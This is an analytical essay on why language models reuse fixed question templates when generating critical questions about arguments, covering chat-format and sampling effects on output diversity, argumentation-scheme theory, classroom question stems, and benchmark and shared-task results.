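Before a prompt reaches an instruction-tuned model, the software usually wraps it in markers that show where the user's turn starts and where the model's answer should begin. Developers call this wrapper a chat template, though it is unrelated to question templates. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat templates reduce the variety of a model's output.

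The researchers tested five models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on nine kinds of task, once with the full chat format and once with the bare instruction. For six of the tasks, they sampled 512 prompts, generated ten answers to each, and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. For the other three, each model wrote 1,024 answers to one instruction, such as a request for a random news story, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the topics, places or titles in those answers. The temperature was always 1.

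The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Here are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only relative of the benchmark's smaller Qwen model:

| Task | Measure | Chat format | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions | Distance in meaning | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Completing short stories | Distance in meaning | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| Recommending travel | Entropy | 1.02 | 3.37 |
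| Recommending books | Entropy | 4.30 | 4.09 |
| Writing news | Entropy | 0.120 | 0.109 |

(The paper's formula for entropy can't give a score above 1, so the researchers presumably reported ordinary entropy.)

To find out which part of the format matters, Yun and colleagues also replaced the special markers with meaningless ones or with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both changes helped only a little. Anything that makes the prompt look like a conversation seems to be enough to narrow the answers. The model's uncertainty about its next token was also lower with the chat format, especially near the start of an answer, where a frame such as "What evidence" would appear.

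*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found a similar effect across fourteen models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Without the chat format, they also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

Removing the chat format adds variety but can make the answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the chat format, then tested it with and without that format. Without it, the score fell from 39% to 24% on school mathematics problems and from 31% to 16% on following precise instructions, but rose from 16% to 30% on programming. Answers written with the chat format also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 general questions. An instruction-tuned model given a bare instruction may continue writing the instruction instead of answering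 it, and a measure of how much outputs differ in meaning would count that as variety.

Training the model without the chat format avoided most of these losses, although programming got worse. Yun and colleagues say this version was about as varied as the chat-trained model given bare instructions, which is true for answering questions. On two of the three story tasks, however, it recovered less than a third of the variety that bare instructions added. For stories, much of the gain seems to come from using a format the model wasn't trained on.

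They also kept the chat format and told a small Llama model to be creative. Asking for variety in such general terms seems unreliable. On short stories, it raised the distance score only from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the bare instruction. The entropy of travel recommendations rose from 2.10 to 3.51, higher than with the bare instruction, but the entropy of book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

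Karouzos and colleagues, however, found that stopping the Olmo 3 Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering lowered quality and didn't restore variety on any task at any stage of training. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This doesn't contradict the chat-format results, because written reasoning and turn markers are different parts of the format.

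The chat format's effect also depends on the weights, since a model has to learn what the format's markers mean. *As a Language Model* (2026) switches the format on and off to separate its effect on how models refer to themselves from that of the weights. For repetition, it may never be possible to separate the two completely, because training can teach a model to repeat itself mainly when the prompt looks like a chat.

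It isn't clear how much of this applies to the critical-question benchmark. All eleven models probably received their usual chat format, so the format alone can't explain why the Qwen models were the most repetitive. Yun and colleagues also measured variety among answers to a single prompt, whereas a question template repeats across many prompts.

### Temperature

Calvo Figueras and Agerri raised the Gemma 2 models' temperature from 0 to 0.6 to reduce repetition. Both models then had an n-gram diversity of 2.45, more than twice that of either Qwen model. The researchers don't give the score at 0, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

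The Qwen models may also have run at a temperature close to 0, and rerunning them at several temperatures would show how strong their habit is. If a model wrote one question per text and always preferred "What evidence" to a single alternative by 60 to 40, then over 34 texts it would use "What evidence" all 34 times at temperature 0, about 23 times at 0.6 and about 20 times at 1. If its preference were 95 to 5, the counts would be 34, 34 and 32. A large drop as temperature rose would therefore mean that the sampling setting had turned a mild preference into a template, while little change would mean that the preference was already strong because of the model, the prompt or both.

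Raising the temperature often does little to reduce repetition. In Yun and colleagues' tests, it increased variety much less with the chat format than with a bare instruction. Too high a temperature also produces bad text. Other common sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety too, which *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) attributes to the way models distribute probability among their options.

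### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues blame typicality bias for much of the loss of variety and propose a prompting method, verbalized sampling, to get around it. The prompt asks the model for several answers in one call, with a probability for each. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for five with probabilities gets something closer to the range of jokes in the pretraining data. When asked for one joke at a time, one model gave the same joke about a car with a flat tyre five times out of five, but it gave five different jokes with verbalized sampling.

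In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as ordinary prompts. The loss in quality depended heavily on the model and the version of the prompt. The table shows results for continuing a poem, with variety first, then quality as judged by another model. Higher is better for both.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One poem per call | 10.6, 68.6 | 10.2, 61.4 |
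| Five poems in a list | 10.6, 65.6 | 21.4, 60.6 |
| Five poems with probabilities | 15.2, 63.7 | 22.4, 61.1 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.6, 60.5 | 21.4, 67.4 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more, and so on | 16.2, 69.6 | 30.4, 69.9 |

GPT-4.1's quality score fell by about eight points in its most varied setting, while Claude's most varied poems were also its highest rated. The judge was an older Claude model, which may have rated Claude's poems too highly. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, but on poems the basic version of the method added 6.4 points of variety for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.6 for the larger GPT-4.1.

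It isn't clear that asking for probabilities is necessary. People rated the difference between pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from verbalized sampling 3.01. The plain list helped much less for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain list usually did as well as a list with probabilities, or better. The paper measured how much of the best possible set of 50 good, distinct answers a model produced. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o reached 11.0% with a plain list and 8.7% when it had to add probabilities.

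They also measured the drawbacks of asking for lists. For each question, they collected 50 answers from one of 18 models, picked at random, and asked for one answer per call, two per call, or as many as possible.

| Answers per call | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

A reward model scored the quality of answers from 1 to 10. Answers later in a list tended to score lower. On another set of questions, average answer length fell from 49.3 to 17.1, so some of the lower quality may reflect shorter answers. Liu and colleagues still consider the long list the best option overall, because the additional distinct answers outweigh the lower quality.

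Asking for a list works partly because the model can take its earlier answers into account and write something else, which it can't do across separate calls. Zelikman, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations*, used this approach to write a children's reading test. They asked GPT-4 for 150 "very diverse" sentences at a time and sampled six completions. After they removed blanks and exact duplicates, 761 of the 900 requested sentences were left. They didn't check whether further batches would keep producing new sentences, and removing exact duplicates doesn't catch a reused frame.

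The benchmark already required a short list of three questions per call. A longer list might not reduce template repetition much, because a model can reuse the same template and change only the words that fill it. For example, it could satisfy a prompt for ten questions by requesting evidence for ten different claims.

Models can be very good at varying the words they put in a template's slots. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual dataset for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. They replaced the harmful words in each English request with labelled slots, such as one for an illicit substance, and translated the resulting templates. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 then generated five ways to fill each template. On average, about 98% of the fills for a slot in one template were distinct. When the model filled the same templates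 with harmless words, about 99% of the templates had no repeated fill.

Across the whole dataset, the ratio of distinct fills to all fills was lower, about 0.7 for the harmful versions and 0.94 for the harmless ones. Some repetition is unavoidable, because thousands of templates need similar fills and a narrow slot has few good answers. For software vulnerabilities, one famous example appeared repeatedly. Distinct fills weren't always usable. A second model rejected 39% to 48% of the harmless versions, often because they were still unsafe.

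In this study, Gemma filled a fixed frame with highly varied content. But the researchers had imposed the frame, and Gemma drew on its general knowledge instead of a text it had to understand, so the result doesn't show that the Qwen models chose their claims well. It does suggest that a prompt meant to break up a template should ask for different kinds of question, such as questions about a definition, a cause and a comparison.

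### Variety lost and variety unexpressed

Training that makes a model more repetitive may remove its ability to give other answers, or may only make those answers less likely under ordinary prompts. In the second case, a better prompt can bring back some of the variety.

Zhang and colleagues have the clearest evidence that much of the missing variety is unexpressed rather than lost. They tested Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on poems at each stage of its training. The base model's variety score was 45.4%. After preference training, the score was 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, which therefore recovered a little more than half of the apparent loss. The rest may be gone, or a different prompt might recover it. Some of it may not be worth recovering, because base models also write more bad poems.

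The same reasoning applies to the "limited capacity for critical engagement" that Calvo Figueras and Agerri suggest. If a changed prompt gets a Qwen model to write good questions of several kinds about the same texts, the model had the capacity even though its default questions didn't show it. The questions have to be Useful as well as different, and the model has to produce them regularly, because a single good one among hundreds could be luck. The prompt also can't supply the critical thinking itself, as it would by pointing out a weak analogy or, to a small extent, by describing argumentation schemes.

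One clear success would show that the model can write better questions, but failing to get them would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose that a capable model would write better questions in response to one in five reasonable prompts, that an incapable model never would, and that the prompts succeed or fail independently. A capable model would then fail five prompts in a row 33% of the time. Someone who initially thought the model was 50% likely to be capable should still think it 25% likely after five failures.

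A prompt can also make a model's output worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes tests in which two instruction-tuned models had to answer without commas, without the word "the" or without bullet points. On a standard set of 80 questions, the answers from Qwen2.5-7B became much less comprehensive in all eight subject areas, with a drop of 51% even in mathematics. This drop doesn't show that the model knew less mathematics. Similarly, if a researcher banned the word "evidence" and the model's questions got worse, the ban itself might have caused the decline.

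The benchmark's automatic scoring would make such a failure even harder to interpret, because it counts a question as not useful if it matches none of the labelled reference questions. Even after Calvo Figueras and Agerri added 1,326 reference questions, the scoring missed about 5% of the Useful ones. Unusual questions are the least likely to have a match, so a prompt that produced original questions could get a lower score than the template. People would need to label the new questions by hand.

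## Question templates as a method of critical thinking

Philosophers and teachers give people question templates to help them think critically. This casts doubt on the premise that a model would vary its questions if it understood each text. If careful people ask the same few questions about every argument of a certain kind, then repeating a template isn't enough to show shallow understanding.

### The appeal to an expert

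Douglas Walton developed most of the theory behind critical questions, and collected argumentation schemes in a 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. An argument that follows a scheme gives you a reason to accept its conclusion until you find something against it. The scheme's critical questions help you look for such objections.

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, set out the appeal to an expert like this:

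- Source *E* is an expert in a subject that includes claim *A*.
- *E* asserts that *A* is true.
- Therefore *A* is true.

In the sunscreen example, *E* is Dr. Smith and *A* is the claim that nobody needs sunscreen in May. The table fills in the six critical questions for this argument.

| Template | Filled in |
|---|---|
| How credible is *E* as an expert source? | How good are Dr. Smith's credentials? |
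| Is *E* an expert in the field that *A* is in? | Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care? |
| What did *E* assert that implies *A*? | What exactly did Dr. Smith say about sunscreen in May? |
| Is *E* personally reliable as a source? | Is Dr. Smith honest? |
| Is *A* consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other skin specialists agree that nobody needs sunscreen in May? |
| Is *E*'s assertion based on evidence? | Has Dr. Smith looked at any data on sunburn in May? |

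Godden and Walton say a good argument needs acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and give it enough support. The second and third questions mainly test the premises, and the other four mainly test how much the premises support the conclusion. For example, even if Dr. Smith is a dermatologist and did say this, the premises may not give the conclusion enough support if no other dermatologist believes it.

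Someone who applied this method to 34 appeals to experts would ask the same six questions each time and change only the details. A count of repeated words would make this person look very formulaic.

### What the lists can and can't do

Godden and Walton describe two views of the lists of questions. On one view, the lists remind people where arguments of a given type usually go wrong. On the other, they set conditions that an argument has to meet. Godden and Walton take a position somewhere in between. Nobody has to ask every question before accepting an argument, but once someone asks one, the argument fails until the speaker gives a satisfactory answer. Good answers to the whole list still don't guarantee a good argument, because the list covers only the typical failings.

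Asking a question can also create obligations for the questioner. "Might Dr. Smith be biased?" can work as an accusation, and Godden and Walton argue that a questioner who uses it as an objection has to be able to back it up. A plain request for evidence makes no accusation, so the person making the argument has to respond first. This makes it a safe default, even for a person or model that hasn't identified what is wrong with the argument.

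J. Anthony Blair, one of several critics of the theory, asked how anyone could determine the right number and kind of questions for a scheme. His complaint is fair, since the number varies between versions of the same list. The list for expert opinion has six questions here. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) uses eight, adapted from the 2008 book, and one system entered in Calvo Figueras and Agerri's later shared task uses five. Godden and Walton reply that a list should contain the common ways in which that type of argument fails, which explains what belongs on the list but doesn't settle how many questions it should have.

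Robert Pinto objected that people can recognise a scheme only after they have worked out the argument's unstated premises, so the scheme can't be what helps them understand the argument. Godden and Walton accept that some analysis has to come first, but think the scheme then helps with the rest. If Pinto is right, choosing the correct list of questions takes some understanding of the argument, so a model that chose well without help would show some evidence of understanding it. Repeating the listed questions afterwards would not count against that evidence.

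Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, argues that many of the schemes are fallacious by the standards of knowledge and justified belief, and Goddu (2021) recommends paying less attention to schemes. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, argues that tying critical questions to schemes has harmed research. If so, we shouldn't judge a question only by whether it appears on the list for the type of argument being questioned. Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, finds the approach theoretically unsatisfactory but useful, because it is easy to teach and apply. The objection to the third premise depends only on the practical point that people can use fixed lists to question arguments well.

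### Questions from templates and questions from models

In a 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared questions made from Walton's lists with questions written by language models. They used 21 passages from US presidential debates and the *Moral Maze*, containing 60 arguments that earlier researchers had labelled by scheme. Annotators filled in the gaps in each template. For an argument from cause to effect, for example, they entered "people are pouring into the USA" as the cause and "Americans might lose their jobs" as the effect.

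Filling in the templates took some judgment. Two annotators agreed well on what to put in the gaps (0.88 on a sample of 174), but for nine of the arguments neither could see how the text fitted its label. The researchers had to correct the grammar of 39% of the questions and threw out ten as meaningless. They ended up with 129 questions about 51 arguments.

For the comparison, two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote 495 questions about the same passages. The researchers removed questions that were too general or misread the text, those that matched none of the labelled arguments, and those whose answers couldn't weaken the argument. This left 137 different questions, or 28%. Some applied to more than one argument, so the table counts 207 question-argument pairs.

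| What the question asks about | From templates | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| The source | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

Calvo Figueras and Agerri recommended using both templates and language models to build reference data, because each method revealed weaknesses that the other missed. Only 52 of the 207 model-generated questions matched one from a template. The models often generated questions about the definition of a term the speaker had used, and no template covered these.

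They also summarise the difference by saying that the template questions are mostly about relations between premises, while the models' questions are about evidence. The table hardly supports the second half. Requests for evidence made up 24% of the template questions and 27% of the model questions, a gap that could easily be chance in samples this small. Their list for arguments from consequences even includes the question "What evidence supports this claim?" Claude later overused almost the same template, but named the claim.

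The gap is much larger for questions about exceptions and sources, which together make up 29% of the template questions and 6% of the model questions. These questions depend more on the type of argument, since asking whether a source is honest is of little use if the argument doesn't rely on one. So the models generated requests for evidence about as often as the template method did, but rarely generated the more specialised questions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the template method uses every question on a list, while a model has to generate a selection. The models are also very old by now.

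*DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) reports that models wrote 75% of the reference questions in the public part of the 2025 benchmark. About a quarter came from Walton's templates, so a model's question can score as Useful because it asks for the same information as a filled-in template.

### Question stems in the classroom

Teachers also use question templates. *Comparison of Self-Questioning, Summarizing, and Notetaking-Review as Strategies for Learning From Lectures* (King, 1992) tested 13 question stems on 56 students in a remedial study-skills course. The stems included "How does … affect …?" and "What are the strengths and weaknesses of …?" One class learned to use the stems to write and answer questions, a second learned to summarise lectures in its own words, and a third reviewed its notes without any training.

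The two trained classes had one training session and four practice sessions. In the final session, all three classes watched a new lecture, studied it for 15 minutes and took a test. The stems were no longer on display, so the students who used them had to write questions from memory. All the students took another test a week later. The table gives the average scores out of 100, adjusted for how well they had done before the training.

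| What the students did | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote and answered questions | 67.2 | 50.9 |
| Wrote summaries | 75.6 | 45.0 |
| Reviewed their notes | 59.5 | 33.7 |

On the first test, the classes trained in questioning and summarising both clearly outscored the class that reviewed notes, but a week later only the questioners did. Their advantage over note review was then 0.87 standard deviations, which is large for a study method but amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers, because each test had only ten multiple-choice items. The questioners and summarisers didn't differ significantly on either test.

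King assigned whole classes to the three methods, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the results. The students who reviewed their notes also did not get the training and feedback. No class wrote questions without stems, so the experiment can't show whether the stems helped or whether any practice at asking and answering questions would have worked as well.

Other research supports the general method more than it supports particular stems. In earlier experiments with high school and college students, King found that questioning with stems led to better test scores than discussion or independent review. Rosenshine (1996), in *Teaching Students to Generate Questions*, reviewed studies in which students learned to write questions about their reading, and found gains in comprehension overall. But the type of question matters, and Bugg and McDaniel (2012) point out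 that a 2010 experiment with positive results hadn't compared types. Brod (2021) notes that most research on learning strategies has used university students, so the results may not hold for other ages.

These studies show that people can use a small set of fixed frames while learning to understand something better, but not that a model using a fixed frame understands the text. In King's experiment, students remembered more a week later, after they had also answered their own questions. A model in the benchmark writes questions without answering them, and writing them doesn't change its weights.

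King chose the students because they were underprepared, and thought that such students might need explicit prompts to connect ideas. A person can therefore use stems whether they understand the material well or poorly, and King had to measure comprehension with a separate test.

Five of the 13 stems also differ from the models' most common templates in having two gaps, so students had to find a relationship between two ideas. During training, the instructor suggested improvements to questions that failed to link ideas from the lecture. A model can fill "What evidence supports the claim that …?" by copying a single sentence, and nobody corrects it if the sentence is a poor choice.

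### Choosing a template by the type of argument

Someone defending the third premise could reply that people who use schemes don't ask the same questions about everything. They first identify the type of argument, then ask the questions that go with that type. A model might instead ask for evidence whatever the argument. Both would reuse templates, but only the person would choose them based on the text.

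Suppose someone argues that a city should close a street to cars because the shops there will then sell more. "What evidence supports the claim that closing the street will increase sales?" is a good question because the argument depends on that prediction, and the standard list of questions for arguments from consequences includes a request for evidence. But a model that responded to every argument with a request for evidence would also produce this question, so one good question doesn't show whether a model recognised the type of argument.

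The sunscreen argument better shows why a question should fit the type of argument. It is an argument from analogy, in which the speaker says you will be fine without sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday. "What evidence supports the claim that you were fine yesterday?" misses the weakness. The speaker can show you an unburned arm, but today may be sunnier or your skin may burn more easily. The more useful question, from the list for analogies, is how the two cases differ.

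However, the same list also includes the question of whether the claim is true of the first case, which is close to asking whether the speaker really was fine yesterday. So even the right list contains questions that miss the weak point of a particular argument, and the questioner still has to choose among them. The evidence template can also address the weak point if its slot is filled with a better claim, as in "What evidence supports the claim that today's sun will be no stronger than yesterday's?" The speaker never made that claim, so to write the question a model would have to identify an unstated premise, the kind of understanding Pinto thought had to come first.

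A third kind of question fits any text, such as Calvo Figueras and Agerri's example, "What assumptions is the argument making?" A model could write this without reading the argument. In their 2024 study, such questions rose from 0% to 33% of Zephyr's output, and from 3% to 12% of Llama 2's, when the prompt included a definition of critical questions. The definition mentions unmasking assumptions, so the models may have just reworded that part as a question.

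It isn't known whether the Qwen and Claude models chose their evidence questions by argument type. A high overall rate of these questions isn't enough to tell, because they are often appropriate. In the 2024 study's lists, fewer than half of the 18 schemes have a question that uses the word "evidence", but those schemes include some of the most common ones and cover about 45% of the labelled arguments in the two debate collections. The benchmark's texts average 3.1 labelled arguments. If a text has three arguments, and each independently has a 45% chance of using one of these schemes, there is an 83% chance that at least one does, so someone who followed the lists could ask for evidence about most texts.

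A better test would match each question to the argument it challenges, then compare how often a model asks for evidence when the argument's scheme lists such a question and when it doesn't. Rates of 50% in both cases, for example, would suggest a habit, while 70% and 20% would suggest that the model was responding to the type of argument. The texts already have scheme labels, so researchers could run this test on the models' existing questions.

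Even a very good questioner wouldn't score 0% in the second case. The capitalism text contains arguments from cause to effect, and the list for that scheme has no explicit request for evidence. Yet the question asking for evidence of the missing surpluses was Useful, because the speaker had asserted them without support. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, note that some critical questions apply general standards for arguments, while others are specific to a scheme. Requests for evidence are usually the general kind, since people can doubt a factual premise in any type of argument.

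The shared task doesn't show whether a model can recognise the type of argument itself either. Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that three of its four best teams used scheme labels. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which gave the model the schemes present in each text along with their question templates. Zhou and colleagues also supplied the schemes. They couldn't find definitions for four of them and substituted similar ones, and for those four the model wrote worse questions than it did with no template. In both systems, people had already identified the type of argument. To test whether a model can do this, researchers would have to give it the templates for all the schemes without the labels and see which ones it used.

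## Whether more varied questions are better questions

Published figures show no clear link between how varied a model's questions are and how many of them are Useful. If varied wording were a reliable sign of understanding, the two should rise together. The critical-question benchmark and the 2025 shared task built on it both report usefulness and diversity, but not the correlation between them. Calculated from their figures, the correlation is slightly positive for the benchmark's models and negative for the shared task's teams, and neither result is distinguishable from zero.

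### The benchmark's eleven models

Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave each question the label of its matching reference question. They did the matching separately with sentence-similarity software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 3. The table gives the percentage of questions labelled Useful by each method, the average of the three percentages, and compression diversity (higher means less repetition).

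| Model | Average | Similarity software | Claude | Gemma 3 | Compression diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.3 | 56.2 | 50.3 | 62.4 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 0.313 |
| o4-mini | 54.1 | 53.3 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 54.0 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 57.2 | 0.282 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.5 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.7 | 57.7 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 0.131 |
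| Gemma-2-9B | 52.1 | 52.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 0.287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.3 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 0.313 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2 | 50.2 | 42.3 | 55.1 | 0.289 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 44.9 | 36.2 | 50.7 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 0.123 |

(In the Calvo Figueras and Agerri preprint, which used an older Gemma model for matching, Claude averaged 56.65 and the smaller DeepSeek model came last with 41.79.)

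The three most repetitive models came first, sixth and last for usefulness. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the whole table:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Claude ranks 1st for usefulness and 9th for diversity, so it adds 8² = 64 to the sum. The sum is 175.5, which gives a correlation of 0.20. If usefulness and diversity were unrelated, eleven models would still give a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. The correlation would have to reach about 0.62 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

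There are too few models to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7.

Even the sign of the correlation depends on the matching method. It is −0.20 with similarity software, 0.29 with Claude and 0.46 with Gemma 3. Similarity software agrees best with human labels on individual questions (a kappa of 0.48, against about 0.40 for the two models). But when Calvo Figueras and Agerri rescored the shared task's submissions, the correlation with the human-checked ranking was highest for Claude, at 0.86, compared with 0.80 for Gemma 3 and 0.69 for the software. Since this is a question about ranking, Claude's 0.29 is probably the best of the three estimates.

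Comparing two sizes of the same model is more informative, because they have much more in common than models like Claude and Llama. In all four families the larger model wrote more Useful questions, by 2.0 percentage points for Gemma 2, 4.3 for Llama 3, 7.4 for DeepSeek and 9.3 for Qwen. Compression diversity changed by 0.008 at most, and for Gemma it fell slightly. If better understanding made questions more varied, diversity should have risen with size too. Diversity seems to depend much more on the model family, which would fit an explanation based on training or default settings. However, there are only four pairs, and size is only a rough stand-in for understanding.

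The usefulness scores are also less precise than they look. The shared task's organisers ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a baseline on the same 34 texts, with nearly the same prompt. After people labelled its unmatched questions, it scored 44.1, compared with an average of 52.7 in the benchmark. That gap is larger than the one between first and ninth place in the table. Gemma-2-9B, the other baseline, scored about the same both times (52.9 and 52.1).

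### Whether the low diversity scores come from repeated runs

The shared task's organisers measured each run separately and then averaged the scores, so their results can help show how much pooling three runs lowered the Qwen models' diversity scores.

One team, DayDreamer, based its questions on the standard lists from argumentation theory in every run, yet its average n-gram diversity was 2.71. Pooling three identical copies of such a run would cut the score to a third, or 0.90, which is close to the two Qwen models' scores of 0.97 and 1.04. If Qwen's three runs had contained different questions, each run would have had to be far more repetitive than DayDreamer's template-based runs to produce scores that low. The comparison is rough, since the questions may differ in length, but it suggests that near-duplicate runs are the main reason for Qwen's low scores.

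Two more settings files for related models suggest near-greedy defaults. Both are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One restricts OwlCap-7B to the most likely token at each step, and the other, apparently for a similar model, sets the temperature to 0.000001. Neither model is in the benchmark, so near-greedy defaults are still unproven for the models that are. Counting how many questions recur word for word across the three runs would settle it.

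Leaving out Claude and the two Qwen models hardly changes the correlation between question variety and usefulness, which is 0.25 across the other eight models.

### The thirteen teams in the shared task

In the shared task, teams built their own systems and submitted up to three runs each. The organisers scored every run with similarity software, then took each team's best run and hand-labelled the questions that had matched no reference.

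| Team | Automatic score | Score after labelling by hand | Compression diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 50.0 | 67.6 | 0.373 |
| COGNAC | 61.8 | 62.7 | 0.287 |
| StateCloud | 47.1 | 59.8 | 0.350 |
| DayDreamer | 55.9 | 58.8 | 0.320 |
| Webis | 52.0 | 56.9 | 0.352 |
| TriLLaMa | 53.9 | 55.9 | 0.366 |
| Mind_Matrix | 42.2 | 55.9 | 0.350 |
| CriticalBrew | 52.0 | 54.9 | 0.349 |
| Lilo&stitch | 49.0 | 53.9 | 0.353 |
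| Tdnguyen | 49.0 | 52.0 | 0.356 |
| ARG2ST | 45.1 | 50.0 | 0.383 |
| CUET_SR34 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 0.331 |
| Nompt | 29.4 | 38.2 | 0.388 |

The rank correlation between the final score and diversity is −0.37. If the two were unrelated, thirteen teams would give a correlation this far from zero about one time in five. Removing a single team can also change the result a lot. The correlation is −0.59 without the winner, ELLIS Alicante, and −0.20 without Nompt, which had the most varied questions and came last.

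The winner, ELLIS Alicante, ranked near the top for diversity, but this is limited evidence that a system can be both useful and varied. The diversity figures are averages over all of a team's runs, while the final score comes from its best run alone. ELLIS Alicante's best run used GPT-4o throughout, and its other two used a small Llama model to write the questions, so its diversity figure of 0.373 mostly reflects the weaker runs.

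A fairer comparison averages usefulness over all the runs as well. When Claude does the matching, COGNAC, the least varied team, then comes first with 62.7, ahead of ELLIS Alicante with 58.2, and the correlation is −0.41. This comparison has its own bias, because the hand-labelled questions that the organisers added to the references came only from each team's best run, which may lower the scores of the other runs.

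#### The organisers' trade-off

Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that giving a system argumentation schemes makes its questions more useful but less diverse. Their main evidence is that the systems COGNAC and DayDreamer, which both used schemes, had the two lowest diversity scores but ranked second and fourth.

The lower-ranked teams fit this pattern less well. CUET_SR34 gave its model the names of the schemes in each text, and its questions were the third least varied, but it came second to last. Nompt's system started by identifying the schemes and produced the most varied questions. According to the organisers, COGNAC's other runs used scheme descriptions, but its best run apparently showed the model reference questions from similar texts instead.

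The systems also used different models. COGNAC and DayDreamer used GPT-4o-mini, while CUET_SR34 fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The organisers report that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that schemes make questions more useful, though schemes may well make them less varied.

Comparing two prompts for the same model avoids most of this. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, gave Gemma 2 the schemes in each text, along with their definitions, examples and standard questions, and told it to follow those questions closely. They found the results "overly rigid or templated" and dropped the method, citing lower scores in early tests.

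Yet the scores Kanadan and colleagues published give no sign that templated wording made the questions worse. On the public texts, Gemma 2 scored 0.72 both with the schemes and with the best ordinary prompt, and on a separate sample set it scored 0.60 with schemes and 0.53 without. The more rigid questions were therefore about as useful as the freer ones. Although the researchers judged the rigidity by eye, and the reference questions taken from the same theoretical lists may have favoured the scheme-based prompt, this is the most direct comparison available.

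### How the winning system used variety and repetition

The winning team used one model, the Questioner, to write a pool of candidate questions about a text, and another, the Judge, to pick the best three. Most of the experiments with this design in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the Questioner and Gemma 2 with 9 billion as the Judge, while the winning run used GPT-4o.

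#### Mixing two kinds of prompt

The team tested the schemes on 79 of the public texts, and the Questioner generated six questions per prompt. The last column excludes questions that matched no reference.

| Prompts for the Questioner | Useful | No match | Useful, of those matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without schemes | 57.7% | 27.4% | 79% |
| All of a text's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% | 28.3% | 79% |
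| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% | 34.2% | 78% |
| One prompt with schemes and one without | 62.4% | 25.7% | 84% |

Adding schemes to a single prompt did not help. Giving each scheme a separate prompt appears to have hurt, but nearly all of the drop comes from questions that matched no reference. About the same share of the questions that the software could score were Useful. So the fall from 57.7% to 51.6% may have more to do with which references were available than with the quality of the questions.

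Merging the questions from both prompts gave the best result. This fits the idea that variety helps, because the Judge could choose between two kinds of question. But the Judge also had more candidates, and 81% of the questions it picked came from the prompt with schemes.

The advantage may not be real, either. A difference of 4.7 points on 79 texts with three questions each could easily be chance. The team later ran what seems to be the same set-up, with six questions from each prompt, three times on all the public texts. It averaged 57.2%, about the same as the single prompt without schemes had scored on the 79 texts. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, because the texts were partly different.

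#### Repeated candidates

If several candidate questions are redundant, the Judge is instructed to assume they are important and choose the most relevant one. The team reports that this rule improved performance but gives no figures.

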